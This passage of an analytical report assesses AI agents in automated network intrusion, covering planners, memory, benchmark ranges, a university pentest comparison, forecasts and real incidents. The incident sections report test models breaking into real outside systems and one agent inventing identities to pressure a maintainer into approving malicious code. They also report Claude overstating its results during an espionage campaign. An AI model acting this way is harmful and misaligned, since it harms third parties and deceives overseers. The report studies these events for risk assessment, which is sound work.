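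The savings come from a smaller comparison on 20 tasks that both systems could solve. CheckMate cost $0.68 per task on average, 53% less than Claude Code, and took 7.75 minutes, 54% less. This implies about $1.45 and 17 minutes for Claude Code. CheckMate was also more consistent, succeeding in all three runs of every task, while Claude Code failed at least once on about a quarter of them.

In one example, CheckMate took three steps and Claude Code took 26. Claude Code abandoned methods that needed only a small correction and switched to new lines of attack before finishing old ones.

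CheckMate also came with ready-made actions for specialised tools, which could explain part of its advantage. To test this, the team gave Claude Code information about the same tools but no planner. In another version, they had it keep a structured written plan. On 20 tasks, every version succeeded at least once, but CheckMate was the cheapest and fastest. The planner therefore mainly made success on those tasks cheaper and more reliable.

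Each target in this study was a single application, so the results do not show how much a planner would help in a long attack across many machines. The results also come from one model, and Anthropic has since released much stronger ones. A newer model might waste fewer steps without a planner, so adding one would help less.

A planner still needs an action model, and writing one by hand was among the main burdens of the older systems. Language models can now do some of this work. *CVE2AP* (October 2026) tested six models on translating public descriptions of 21 known flaws into PDDL, the planning language that Boddy and colleagues used for their office model. GPT-5.5 did best. Its syntax was correct in 86.9% of cases, and in 78.6% of cases Metric-FF, the planner that Boddy and colleagues used in 2005, could find an attack in the result. Sending Metric-FF's error messages back to the models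 improved their output more consistently than giving them examples or a template.

A planner can accept a description that misrepresents the flaw. Another language model rated 93.1% of GPT-5.5's descriptions as faithful, but only 53.8% passed an automatic similarity check, so it is unclear how many are faithful. Each description also covers only one flaw, whereas the older planners were most useful for combining several. Still, the project combines the two traditions by having language models write the formal descriptions and a planner check them. GPT-5.5 is no longer OpenAI's newest model, so better results are probably possible already.

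### Is forgetting still the problem?

Many researchers have blamed poor planning on memory. Huang, Dave and colleagues (2025) found in *From Capabilities to Performance* that agents from the GPT-4 period often repeated commands they had already completed. In *Hackers or Hallucinators?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (April 2026) still considered memory management a key factor in the performance of systems running DeepSeek V3.2.

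Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues (2026), in *Big Enough to Break Out*, tested this explanation by giving agents a lasting record of what they had already examined. Claude Opus 4.8, running in a newer version of PentestGPT, broke into three practice machines in every valid run, with or without the record. The record could not help much because the agent never repeated a search it had already done. Each setup had only two or three runs on each machine, and the model may have seen the machines' public solutions in training.

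An older version of PentestGPT, running the open-weight model Kimi K2.5, solved only the easiest machine. In one failed run, it found a file whose name was the password but did not recognise this. It tried the file's contents instead, then spent about ten rounds guessing passwords.

Lovelace and colleagues also made three exploratory runs on a longer target with Claude Opus 5. All three used up their limit of 60 decisions without gaining a foothold. The agent spent nearly all its effort examining and testing the same two services in increasing detail. In two of the runs, the final record contains no exploit attempts. The third run had four, and all failed. The agent never repeated an identical task, so forgetting doesn't seem to explain the failure.

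This is the best recent evidence in these studies that planning problems can persist after memory problems are solved. But it comes from only three runs, and a target crash disrupted one of them. The software may also be part of the cause, because it made the model choose one task at a time from six fixed types. PentestGPT's developers had seen the same behaviour with the same software on the same target. Opus 5 might have done better if it could have organised its own work.

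### Lasting need or temporary aid?

Deng and colleagues argue that agents will keep needing explicit planning, because long attacks are hard for structural reasons that stronger models will not remove. Their best evidence is a test with GPT-5.2 in which they added the parts of PentestGPT v2 one at a time. On GOAD, the agent captured two of the five hosts with or without better tools. Adding the planning component raised this to three, and adding memory raised it to four, so planning and memory each account for one host on one network.

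The opposite view is that explicit planning makes up for weaknesses that models will outgrow. Deng and colleagues themselves describe most earlier systems as workarounds for models with short memories and poor knowledge of tools. They point out that the five systems solved between 27% and 39% of the web challenges with GPT-4o, and between 40% and 49% with GPT-5, so the best system's relative advantage over the worst had halved. In percentage points, though, the gap only shrank from 12 to 9, and it was 11 among the four systems they later ran with GPT-5.2. Better models raised every system's score, but these figures don't show that the differences between systems were disappearing.

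Peng and colleagues offer better evidence for this view. They compared 13 purpose-built systems with two general coding agents given only simple instructions, all running DeepSeek V3.2 on 22 web challenges. The general agents scored 72 and 69 out of 130 points, and each beat nine of the 13. The best two purpose-built systems scored 88 and 83, so good design still helped.

Explicit planning did not reliably lead to a high score. One system that plans and replans as it works scored 83, but PentestGPT, which keeps a tree of tasks, came last with 18. All the systems struggled with the hardest challenges, where the best score was 15 out of 40 and the general agents scored 5 each. DeepSeek V3.2 was also far from the strongest model available by the end of 2026.

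Results on AISI's ranges are the strongest evidence that a separate planner is not essential. In February 2026, Deng and colleagues wrote that their results suggested fully autonomous penetration testing "remains distant". Two months later, Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones with only simple supporting software, and by December two newer models had solved Zero Energy.

These successes don't prove that the models plan efficiently, since their large token budgets could allow for many failed attempts. General agents also write down part of their plans. Claude Code, for example, maintains a to-do list by default, which is a loose form of explicit planning.

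On the whole, the evidence suggests that the strongest models no longer need a formal planner to complete a long attack. CheckMate's results suggest that a planner might still make them cheaper to run or more reliable, but this remains an open question.

A fair test would run the same model with and without a planner, using the same tools and budget, on attacks of different lengths, and repeat the comparison with each new generation of models. If agents need a planner only until models improve, the planner's advantage should shrink with each generation, even on the longest attacks. Otherwise, the advantage should persist, and probably grow with the number of steps. None of these studies followed the same comparison across enough generations to tell. Wang and colleagues compared their planner with an agent running one model, and the systems that Peng and colleagues compared differed in much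 more than planning.

Researchers would also need tests in which the right decision is to stop. Deng and colleagues note that practice challenges always have a solution, while a real system may have no exploitable weakness. On a solvable challenge, an agent that never gives up loses only time and money, and may eventually succeed. Even Zero Energy, where nobody planted a route, turned out to have one. High scores on such tests therefore reveal little about whether agents can recognise when an attack is no longer worth continuing, a decision that the POMDP researchers built into their model in 2012.

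## How far do test results carry over to defended organisations?

Researchers have mostly tested automated attack tools on networks simpler than those the tools were meant for. They have also mostly left out defenders who would notice an attack and respond to it.

| Method | Main test networks | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| Attack graphs | Over 50,000 simulated hosts, and up to 3,400 real ones | None needed, because the programs only drew maps |
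| Classical planning | Up to 480 simulated machines of four types | None |
| POMDP planning | About 100 simulated machines | None, though the model could include a cost for the risk of detection |
| Reinforcement learning | About 40 simulated hosts, or 16 on virtual machines | Usually none, though CyberBattleSim wiped captured machines at preset rates |
| Language model agents | About 20 working machines on The Last Ones | None on The Last Ones, and only automated software on Zero Energy |

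The more realistic test networks were smaller. None of the tests involved an attack on real software in a network the size of a large organisation's while a security team defended it.

### The missing defender

Hoffmann left the defender out of his survey "to focus on simpler things first". He also doubted that a single intrusion is much of a contest between two players, because the game is "basically over" once the defender notices the intrusion. Companies traditionally use penetration tests to strengthen their defences before an attack, so a tool for such tests could reasonably ignore what happens during one.

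If being noticed does end an attack, leaving out the defender makes long attacks look much easier than they are. Suppose a defender has the same chance, d, of noticing each step, independently of the others. An attack of n steps then finishes unnoticed with probability (1 − d)ⁿ. For an attack of 32 steps, the length of The Last Ones, this gives:

- 72% if the defender notices 1% of steps
- 19% if the defender notices 5%
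- 3% if the defender notices 10%

Real steps differ greatly in how noticeable they are, so these figures only illustrate how much a small chance of detection could matter. Scores from an undefended range are measured with no chance of detection.

AISI acknowledged in mid-2026 that its ranges lacked "active defenders and defensive tooling, and alert penalties", which real, well-defended networks have. It has since described the network in The Last Ones as "small, weakly defended". Zero Energy added protective software, but no security team was watching, as Thesis9 points out in *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

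An exercise with human attackers gives some idea of how defenders affect an attack. In 2026 CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, published the results of its team running the same attack on two critical infrastructure organisations at the same time, with their permission. IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) reports that staff at one organisation caught the first malicious program and took the affected machines off the network after 10, 2 and 20 minutes. At the other, thousands of false alarms hid the real ones and nobody responded.

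CISA's team took over the whole Windows network at both organisations and reached the systems that each had named as its most sensitive. *CISA identifies security hurdles that led to very different results* (Geller, 2026) emphasises the contrast between the two exercises, which was in how the defenders responded.

So Hoffmann's "basically over" seems too simple, because a skilled team can lose several machines and still succeed. But two organisations are a very small sample, and an authorised team may be able to continue after a detection that, in a real attack, would lead the organisation to take more drastic measures.

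The exercise also had no AI attackers, so it can't show how a language model agent would cope. A defender who disconnects a captured machine takes away access the attacker already had. The monotonic assumption ruled out such losses. No security team disconnects machines on AISI's ranges, so an agent can finish them without having to recover from losing access.

A direct measurement would require running the same agent on the same network with and without a defender. Human defenders are expensive and would learn from one run to the next, so an automated defender would be easier to use in repeated tests, though it might not represent a real organisation well. In September 2026 Dave Chismon, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued that defenders can't use AI as freely as attackers. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026)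 summarises his argument. An attacker's program can usually tell whether an exploit worked, while a defender often has no clear sign of success. A defender also acts on live systems, where a mistaken firewall rule could do as much damage as an attack. Chismon called safe autonomous defence an unsolved problem. A test range whose automated defender could immediately disconnect anything would therefore be better defended, in that respect, than most real networks.

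### Agents and professionals on a university network

The most informative published test outside a purpose-built range took place at a large research university. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), Lin, Jones and colleagues had ten professionals and several AI agents look for vulnerabilities in the university's computer science networks. The networks were in use at the time and had about 8,000 hosts, mostly Unix machines, in 12 subnets.

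Everyone started with an account that had a student's permissions. The professionals each received $2,000 and had up to ten hours of active work. In ARTEMIS, the researchers' own system, a supervisor model assigns tasks to other models and a separate module checks the findings. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten counted.

Each vulnerability earned points for technical complexity (TC) and for severity (W), and the total score was:

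S = Σᵢ (TCᵢ + Wᵢ)

Findings earned points for severity, from 1 for minor interest to 8 for a critical flaw. Exploiting a flaw earned full points for the difficulty of the exploit, while confirming the flaw without exploiting it earned slightly fewer.

| Participant | Valid findings | Share of reports that were valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS with several models | 9 | 82% | 95.2 |
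| Second-highest professional | 8 | 100% | 90.0 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 6 | 55% | 53.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 4 | 57% | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 100% | 25.4 |
| CyAgent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 | 57% | 23.6 |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 4 | 80% | 19.4 |

The better version of ARTEMIS came second overall. It would also have come second on severity alone and third on complexity alone, so its high rank doesn't depend on the choice of scoring formula. Three other agents found nothing. Claude Code and another system refused the task, and Incalmo stalled while gathering information because it had to follow a rigid graph of tasks.

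ARTEMIS reported more false findings than the professionals, including failed logins that it reported as successful. It missed a serious flaw that eight of the ten professionals found, because reaching it involved a graphical interface. But it exploited a flaw in an old server that none of the professionals found, because their browsers would not open the server's page. The researchers later gave the GPT-5 version hints about four flaws that ARTEMIS had missed, and it found each one with at least one level of hint. They concluded that it had more trouble recognising flaws than exploiting them.

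The paper compares ARTEMIS at $18 an hour with a professional at $60, but the $18 version, which used GPT-5, came seventh of the 15 participants that found anything. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, almost as much as the professional.

The study also allows a direct check on whether test scores carry over. Lin and colleagues ran GPT-5 on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, and it solved 48.6% with ARTEMIS and 45.9% with CyAgent, a difference they attributed to chance. On the university network, GPT-5 scored 53.2 with ARTEMIS and 19.4 with CyAgent. Almost none of this gap appeared on the puzzles, probably because they don't require an agent to keep track of thousands of machines for hours. CyAgent also did better on the puzzles with GPT-5 than with Claude Sonnet 4, but slightly worse on the network. The researchers had too few runs for statistical tests, so the exact scores may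 not be reliable.

The network was hundreds of times larger than AISI's, which partly fills a gap in the evidence from ranges. But participants only had to find vulnerabilities, not reach a particular target through a chain of machines, so the test does not show that an agent could complete a long attack on a network of that size.

The study also didn't test a normal defence. The university had patching rules, firewalls and, on its more sensitive systems, software for detecting intruders. But the IT staff knew about the test and manually approved flagged actions that they would otherwise have stopped. A researcher also watched the agents throughout and could have ended the session. The professionals worked under artificial limits too, including less time than the one to two weeks that most penetration tests last.

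In a similar test, AISI staff used several advanced models over two weeks to look for configuration mistakes in a staging copy of AISI's research platform, and they found and fixed several real issues. This is further evidence that models can find weaknesses that nobody planted, though in this case defenders were using the models.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group had used Claude Code in a real espionage campaign, which the company had detected that September. Anthropic was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The group targeted about thirty organisations around the world, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a small number of them.

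Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation. It also found that Claude often overstated its results and sometimes reported login details that did not work, so the attackers had to check its claims.

The campaign's targets had not agreed to a test, and nobody had relaxed their defences for one. In this respect, the campaign is better evidence than the university study or any test on a range. Lin and colleagues cite it as a sign that attackers, including states, had begun to use AI in their operations.

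The attacks Anthropic reported are weaker evidence of what the model could do alone, because people chose the targets and made the main decisions. Most of the attempts apparently failed, but the public account does not show how many were stopped by defenders and how many failed because of the model's mistakes. The evidence also comes mainly from Anthropic, which did not name the victims, so outsiders can't judge how well those organisations were protected.

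### Models under test that reached real systems

In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations. Martin reports that most of them got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details. AISI disclosed its own incident in August.

| Tester or developer | What happened | Who disclosed or confirmed it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A model under test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | OpenAI |
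| Anthropic | Claude models broke into outside systems in four incidents | Anthropic |
| Meta | A model entered another company's systems | Meta |
| Google | Gemini breached three companies | Google |
| AISI | Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions, but the most serious attempts failed | AISI |

*AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing* (Alspach, 2026) describes the OpenAI and Anthropic cases as models breaking free of their constraints during hacking tests. In Anthropic's four cases, the testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded in September 2026 that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. The models therefore attacked real systems as if those systems were part of an exercise.

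AISI's *Incident Report* gives the most detailed figures. Seven models attempted a challenge on two ranges, in 122 runs altogether. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the models' cyber safeguards. In ten runs, agents took unrequested actions against real people and organisations.

Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one run. This implies Mythos 5 went beyond the test in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). These percentages don't show how often the models would do this elsewhere. Most of the activity came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and reused things an earlier one had left online, so the runs were not independent. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the challenge appear unsolvable within the rules.

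In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. Without being told to deceive anyone, it invented several identities and used them to press one of the project's maintainers, a real person, to approve the code. The maintainer refused. The ranges could not test this kind of deception, which was one of Hoffmann's examples.

This is also one of the few cases in which an agent faced someone defending a real system who did not know about the test. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but warned that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. This one refusal doesn't show how often other people would have refused.

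### What the real cases can and cannot show

These cases show that language model agents can get into the systems of real organisations, including organisations that had not agreed to a test. Planted weaknesses and unrealistic software therefore cannot explain all of the agents' success on test ranges.

These incidents do not show how often an agent would succeed, because for most of them only the successful attacks are public, not the number of attempts. AISI did publish its total of 122 runs, but the agents were set a challenge on a range, so ten out of 122 is the rate at which they strayed outside the range, not the success rate of attacks. The espionage campaign had about thirty targets, but Anthropic said only that the number of successes was small, and the attackers had picked the targets.

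The organisations were not a random sample either. A model that strays onto the internet is most likely to get into systems that are easy to enter, which fits Martin's description of basic methods. Such a case is poor evidence about whether the model could have entered a better-protected organisation. The number of known cases could mislead in either direction, because a model that tries to enter a real system and fails may leave nothing to report, while a successful attack may go unnoticed.

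Irregular's *FrontierCyber* argues that models' discoveries of flaws in real products are hard to reproduce or to compare between models, so they can't replace systematic measurement. Irregular sells that kind of measurement, but the argument is sound. Ranges do give repeatable success rates, but for networks that differ from real ones in known ways.

According to Martin, software makers had issued patches at record rates by late September 2026, but no comparable rise in cyberattacks had appeared. This counts against the idea that the new models had already made successful attacks common. It is less informative about what the models could do, because developers put safeguards on the public versions and criminals may take time to adopt new tools.

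### How representative are weak ranges?

A weakly defended range may still be a good model of many organisations. The second organisation in CISA's exercise provided critical infrastructure and had a security team, but nobody there responded to the attack. NCSC's *Cyber chief* warns that "tech on the cheap" has left British organisations exposed to AI that finds and exploits longstanding weaknesses. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* says that progress in AI changes the risk calculation for all organisations.

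The NCSC's job is to persuade organisations to improve their security, so it has a reason to stress their weaknesses. But CISA's exercise and the basic methods used in the 2026 incidents support its view. They suggest that a range without an effective defender is realistic for some organisations, perhaps many, though none of this evidence shows what proportion.

A weakly defended organisation's network can still differ from a range in other ways. A neglected network may have thousands of machines, forgotten systems and outdated records. This could give an agent more ways in, but also far more to search through and more chances to waste time on the wrong machines. The university study suggests that such differences matter, because two systems that ran the same model and did equally well on puzzles performed very differently on a large, untidy network.

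How much the weak ranges matter also depends on what the attacker wants. A criminal gang that will accept any victim can try many organisations and needs to succeed only occasionally. If an agent had a 10% chance against each of thirty organisations, and the attempts were independent, the chance of getting into at least one would be:

1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%

An attacker who needs to breach one particular organisation would still have only a 10% chance. Success on weakly defended ranges is a serious warning about the gang, even if most organisations are better protected than they are, because the gang can choose easier victims. An attacker who wants the records of one well-defended company doesn't have that choice, and the public tests provide very little evidence about how an agent would do against that company's security team.

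## How should this history shape forecasts?

Someone forecasting what AI intruders will do next could draw any of three lessons from this history.

One lesson from this history is to be cautious about forecasting from test results. Attack graph programs, planners and reinforcement learning agents all did well on test networks, but none became an automated intruder. Language model agents have had most of their successes on small ranges with no security team, so their scores could predict real intrusions equally poorly.

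Another view is that the old failures hardly matter now. A poor record is useful for forecasting only if the new systems resemble the old ones. The older programs lacked the background knowledge that language models learned from their training text, so language models may not fail for the same reasons.

AI's abilities may also grow quickly while their effects arrive slowly. For example, attack graphs of accounts took at least seven years to go from a research paper to a standard product. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan make a similar argument about AI in general in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026).

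Comparing past expectations with what happened is one way to test these lessons.

### What would a reader have expected in 2023?

By the end of 2023, the planning and reinforcement learning papers supported fairly modest expectations:

| Subject | Reasonable expectation in 2023 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on live machines | Control of small laboratory networks, using techniques that people had coded by hand | All 32 steps of The Last Ones, with no hand-written techniques |
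| Flaws an agent can exploit | A short list that people prepare | Some unreported flaws in ordinary products |
| Networks the agent has never seen | Poor results without varied practice | Success on Zero Energy the first time AISI used it |
| Source of the next advance | Better simulators and faster solvers | General-purpose language models |

Extending the trends in those papers would have produced a badly wrong forecast. In NASimEmu, each new exploit needed its own code, so at that pace agents in 2026 would have had a few more exploits and somewhat larger practice networks.

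A reader could have made a better forecast by asking why the older systems had failed. Hoffmann and the POMDP researchers had described a shortage of background knowledge, and by 2023 GPT-4 could suggest sensible attack steps, so that reader would have known to watch systems that had this knowledge. But the same literature offered other explanations, such as rare rewards and the huge number of possible action sequences, and didn't show which obstacle mattered most. It also didn't predict when the obstacles would be overcome. In 2024, even Deng and colleagues, who worked directly with language models, thought full automation was out of reach.

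The comparison therefore supports the view that a lack of knowledge had held back automated attack planning. But this explains the jump only in hindsight, and no one in 2023 could have used it to predict that the jump would happen within three years.

### The NCSC's successive forecasts

Britain's NCSC has published several forecasts of how AI will change cyberattacks. They use the British government's standard probability scale, on which "unlikely" means a chance of about 25% to 35% and "highly likely" means 80% to 90%.

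In January 2024, NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* predicted that over the next two years AI would help attackers most with deceiving people. For lateral movement, which means going from one machine to another inside a network, it expected AI to give skilled attackers minimal help and novices none. The forecast assumed no significant breakthrough in transformative AI, meaning AI advanced enough to change society, and NCSC said this assumption needed to stay under review.

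The espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 fell within those two years. Anthropic estimated that AI did most of the work, which is hard to reconcile with minimal help, although the company's public account gives no separate figure for lateral movement. Three months after the two years ended, Claude Mythos Preview moved through all of The Last Ones without human help.

In May 2025, NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* judged that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were "unlikely to 2027" and that skilled people would need to stay involved. It also warned that "technical surprise is likely".

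Whether events have overtaken this forecast depends on what counts as such an attack:

- On Zero Energy, models planned and carried out an advanced attack, but they started with access to the internal network and nobody was defending it.
- In the incidents of summer 2026, models entered real systems that nobody had told them to attack, but mostly by basic means.
- In the espionage campaign, the targets were real and well chosen, but people made the main decisions.

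No public case combines real targets, advanced methods and full automation, so the forecast has held if read strictly. It called this combination "unlikely", which still left roughly a 30% chance of it happening. But anyone who used the forecast to predict what models could do in tests by the end of 2026 would have underestimated them.

The newest forecasts run to 2028. They appear in the NCSC's threat assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, and in its annual review, published on 3 November 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *NCSC annual review* that the centre thinks it highly likely that attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure by 2028. (Ransomware locks an organisation's data until it pays.) The centre also thinks it highly likely that China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in their cyber operations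 by then. These events would not require full automation, since people could still direct an attack that used AI-powered malware.

The annual review also predicts that hostile groups will use AI more to expand their existing methods than to find new vulnerabilities, according to AsiaOne's *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* (2026). In the week before the review came out, governments and companies were working on urgent updates because AI had helped find two critical flaws in a programming language that 70% of websites depend on. The prediction could still be right, because it concerns what attackers will choose to do, and they have little reason to look for new flaws if old ones still work.

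On 1 December, after the Zero Energy results, the NCSC gave a stronger warning. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* quotes it as saying it is "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, particularly those that fall short of official security standards. The NCSC added that such attacks would probably be detectable. It also warned that any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is now likely to be out of date, which would include its own assessment of May 2025.

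Over these three years, the NCSC's view that AI would mainly make familiar methods faster and more common has held up well, and better than its estimates of how much work attackers would still have to do themselves.

### Have forecasters generally expected too little?

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The public and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting competitions) underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the companies had reached $100 billion by July.

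Forecasts about hacking show a similar error. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares a survey's median forecasts with the actual results. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics, was 40%, and the actual result was 40.7%. The forecasts for two other tests were fairly close. On Cybench, the set of hacking puzzles that Lin and colleagues also used, the forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

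These results are a reason to expect advances sooner, but they are weaker evidence than a long list of misses suggests. If AI in general improves faster than people expect, forecasts about revenue and hacking will both be too low, so the misses are closer to one large surprise than to many separate ones. Todd's 18 months were also a period of unusually rapid progress, and a forecaster who had doubled every estimate would do well only until progress slowed.

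Researchers who extended trend lines instead of relying on judgement also had to revise their estimates. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. At the slower rate, task length grows by a factor of 2.8 in one year and 8 in two, compared with 5.9 and 34 at the faster rate.

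A separate study by the research firm Lyptus found a similar acceleration. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024.

Then Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded both of AISI's trend lines. AISI could not tell whether this was a one-time break from the trend or the start of a faster one. Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks on every attempt, so the test could not measure the upper limit of its abilities.

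### Why can progress look so sudden?

Part of the explanation may be arithmetic. An attack with many steps succeeds only if every step does. If an agent completes each step with probability p, and the steps are independent, it completes an attack of n steps with probability:

P = pⁿ

| Reliability per step | Attack of 10 steps | Attack of 32 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 3% |
| 95% | 60% | 19% |
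| 99% | 90% | 72% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% |

An increase in an agent's success rate per step from 95% to 99% would hardly show in a test of single steps. In an attack of 32 steps, it raises the chance of completing the whole attack from about 19% to about 72%, if every step must succeed and each succeeds independently at the same rate. Under these simple assumptions, the increase from 3 to 6 completed attempts in ten between the two versions of Mythos Preview would require the success rate per step to rise from 96.3% to 98.4%.

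Real attacks differ from this model in several ways, one of which is that agents can retry. If each attempt at a step works 70% of the time, an agent with one attempt per step would complete all 32 steps about once in 90,000 runs. With three independent attempts per step, it would succeed at each step 97.3% of the time (1 − 0.3³) and finish 42% of its runs. Allowing more retries is one way a larger budget can greatly raise an agent's success rate.

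An agent is also more likely to reach its target if it has more than one route. With two independent routes and a 19% chance of success on each, its overall chance is about 35%.

But attempts are often not independent. An agent that lacks the skill for a step will fail however often it tries, and some mistakes, such as crashing a machine, can permanently block a route. The results for Claude Opus 4.6 suggest that some steps on The Last Ones are much harder than others. If it had been equally reliable at every step, its average of 16 steps would imply that it finished about 22% of its runs, but it finished none of the ten. Even with equal reliability, that would happen by chance about 9% of the time, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

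A sudden jump can therefore come from slightly better performance at every step or from a single new skill. AISI notes that it cannot tell from its records of where models stop whether they lacked the skill for that step or could not keep a long attack going. The jump on Zero Energy between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra has the same ambiguity.

Counting only complete attacks makes progress look more sudden. On The Last Ones, the average number of steps completed rose from 16 with Opus 4.6 to 22 with Mythos Preview, while the number of complete attacks rose from none to three. Someone who followed the average would have had some warning.

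### Forecasting test scores

Further improvement on tests like today's is a safe forecast. Forecasters have tended to expect too little improvement, and cautious forecasts based on the older systems would have been wrong about these scores for most of 2026.

The tests themselves may not last, however, as Zero Energy showed. A high score on the next undefended range of about the same size would add little to what is already known. AISI plans to add active defences to its ranges, and forecasts of scores on the defended ranges should be much less certain because there are no comparable earlier results. Scores on Irregular's FrontierCyber tests can also still rise, because GPT-6 Astra solved none of the Elite challenges.

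### Forecasting the spread to open-weight models

Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. Its developer can't monitor what people do with it, ban a user or withdraw it after release. The delay before open-weight models match the best closed ones therefore gives defenders time to prepare.

In July 2026, AISI estimated this delay at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The best open-weight model it tested was GLM-5.2, from June 2026:

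- On AISI's shorter cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.
- On the ranges, it performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier.

AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has few of them. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, was only five months behind on the shorter tasks, but on The Last Ones it did worse than a closed model released seven months before it. Long attacks may therefore spread later than the individual skills they require. Each added step is also another chance to fail, which would suggest the same delay.

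Price is unlikely to delay the spread. AISI estimated that a 100-million-token run on a range cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the two Claude models.

If the delay stays between 4 and 7 months, an open-weight model should match Mythos Preview's April results by about November 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra's November results between March and June 2027. With a 10-month delay, those dates would be February and September 2027. KBY Technologies reports a less exact forecast from the NCSC, which expects comparable cyber capability to reach open models during 2027.

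These dates depend on open-weight developers matching the latest jumps as quickly as they matched earlier, smaller improvements. AISI says its results do not predict this. Developers could also decide not to publish the weights of their strongest models.

### Forecasting real harm

Of this history's lessons, the one about slow effects has best matched events so far. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform cyberattacks and defence, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months." Five months later, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were discovering far more vulnerabilities, but experts had not seen a corresponding rise in exploitation.

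Figures from the security firm VulnCheck are a little less reassuring. The news site Clubic reports in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) that researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 flaws by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%.

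A steady share of a much larger total still means more exploited flaws. If the 1.4% applies to each year's new flaws, it comes to about 1,400 exploited flaws in 2026 and fewer than 700 in 2025. This could fit Martin's account if attackers now use a wider range of flaws against a similar number of victims, or if the two sources count exploitation differently. The 2026 figure may also rise, because attackers can start to exploit a flaw long after it is recorded. These numbers also don't measure damage, and one flaw in a popular product can do more harm than hundreds of others.

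Familiar methods still account for most successful attacks. In the year to August 2026, 88% of the incidents at large British organisations began in one of four ways, which Constantin lists as attacks on public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts and attacks on remote services. AI can help with all four, so the figure doesn't show how many of these attacks involved it or whether attackers have been slow to adopt it. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, expects more incidents, but "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" (The Straits Times, *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*, 2026). He is concerned that AI lets attackers find and exploit old weaknesses on a far larger scale.

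Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how people and organisations change than on what AI can do. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks.

Cyberattacks fit this argument only partly. An attacker can check whether a break-in worked, so intrusion is probably among the skills that improve fastest. Chismon, the NCSC official, makes the same point about checking to explain why attackers can automate more freely than defenders. A small criminal group also has fewer internal obstacles to new technology than a bank or a hospital.

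Slow organisational change delays the benefits of AI in most of the economy, but in security it can also increase harm, because a company that is slow to install updates leaves attackers more time. Martin reports that even groups linked to foreign states often got in through flaws that already had a patch. Slow institutional change is therefore a reason to expect both that AI's effects will take time and that attackers will find easy targets for years. Kapoor and his co-authors seem to recognise the danger, since they call the resilience of society the most neglected defence against AI risks.

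The NCSC's publications differ on whether AI will favour attackers or defenders. Chismon expected AI-enabled attacks to grow as automated defences struggled to keep up. According to the November review, the "structural advantage will remain with defenders" because they own the systems and can change them, but they will have to invest to realise that advantage. Both could be right at different times, if attackers gain first and organisations that can afford better defences catch up later.

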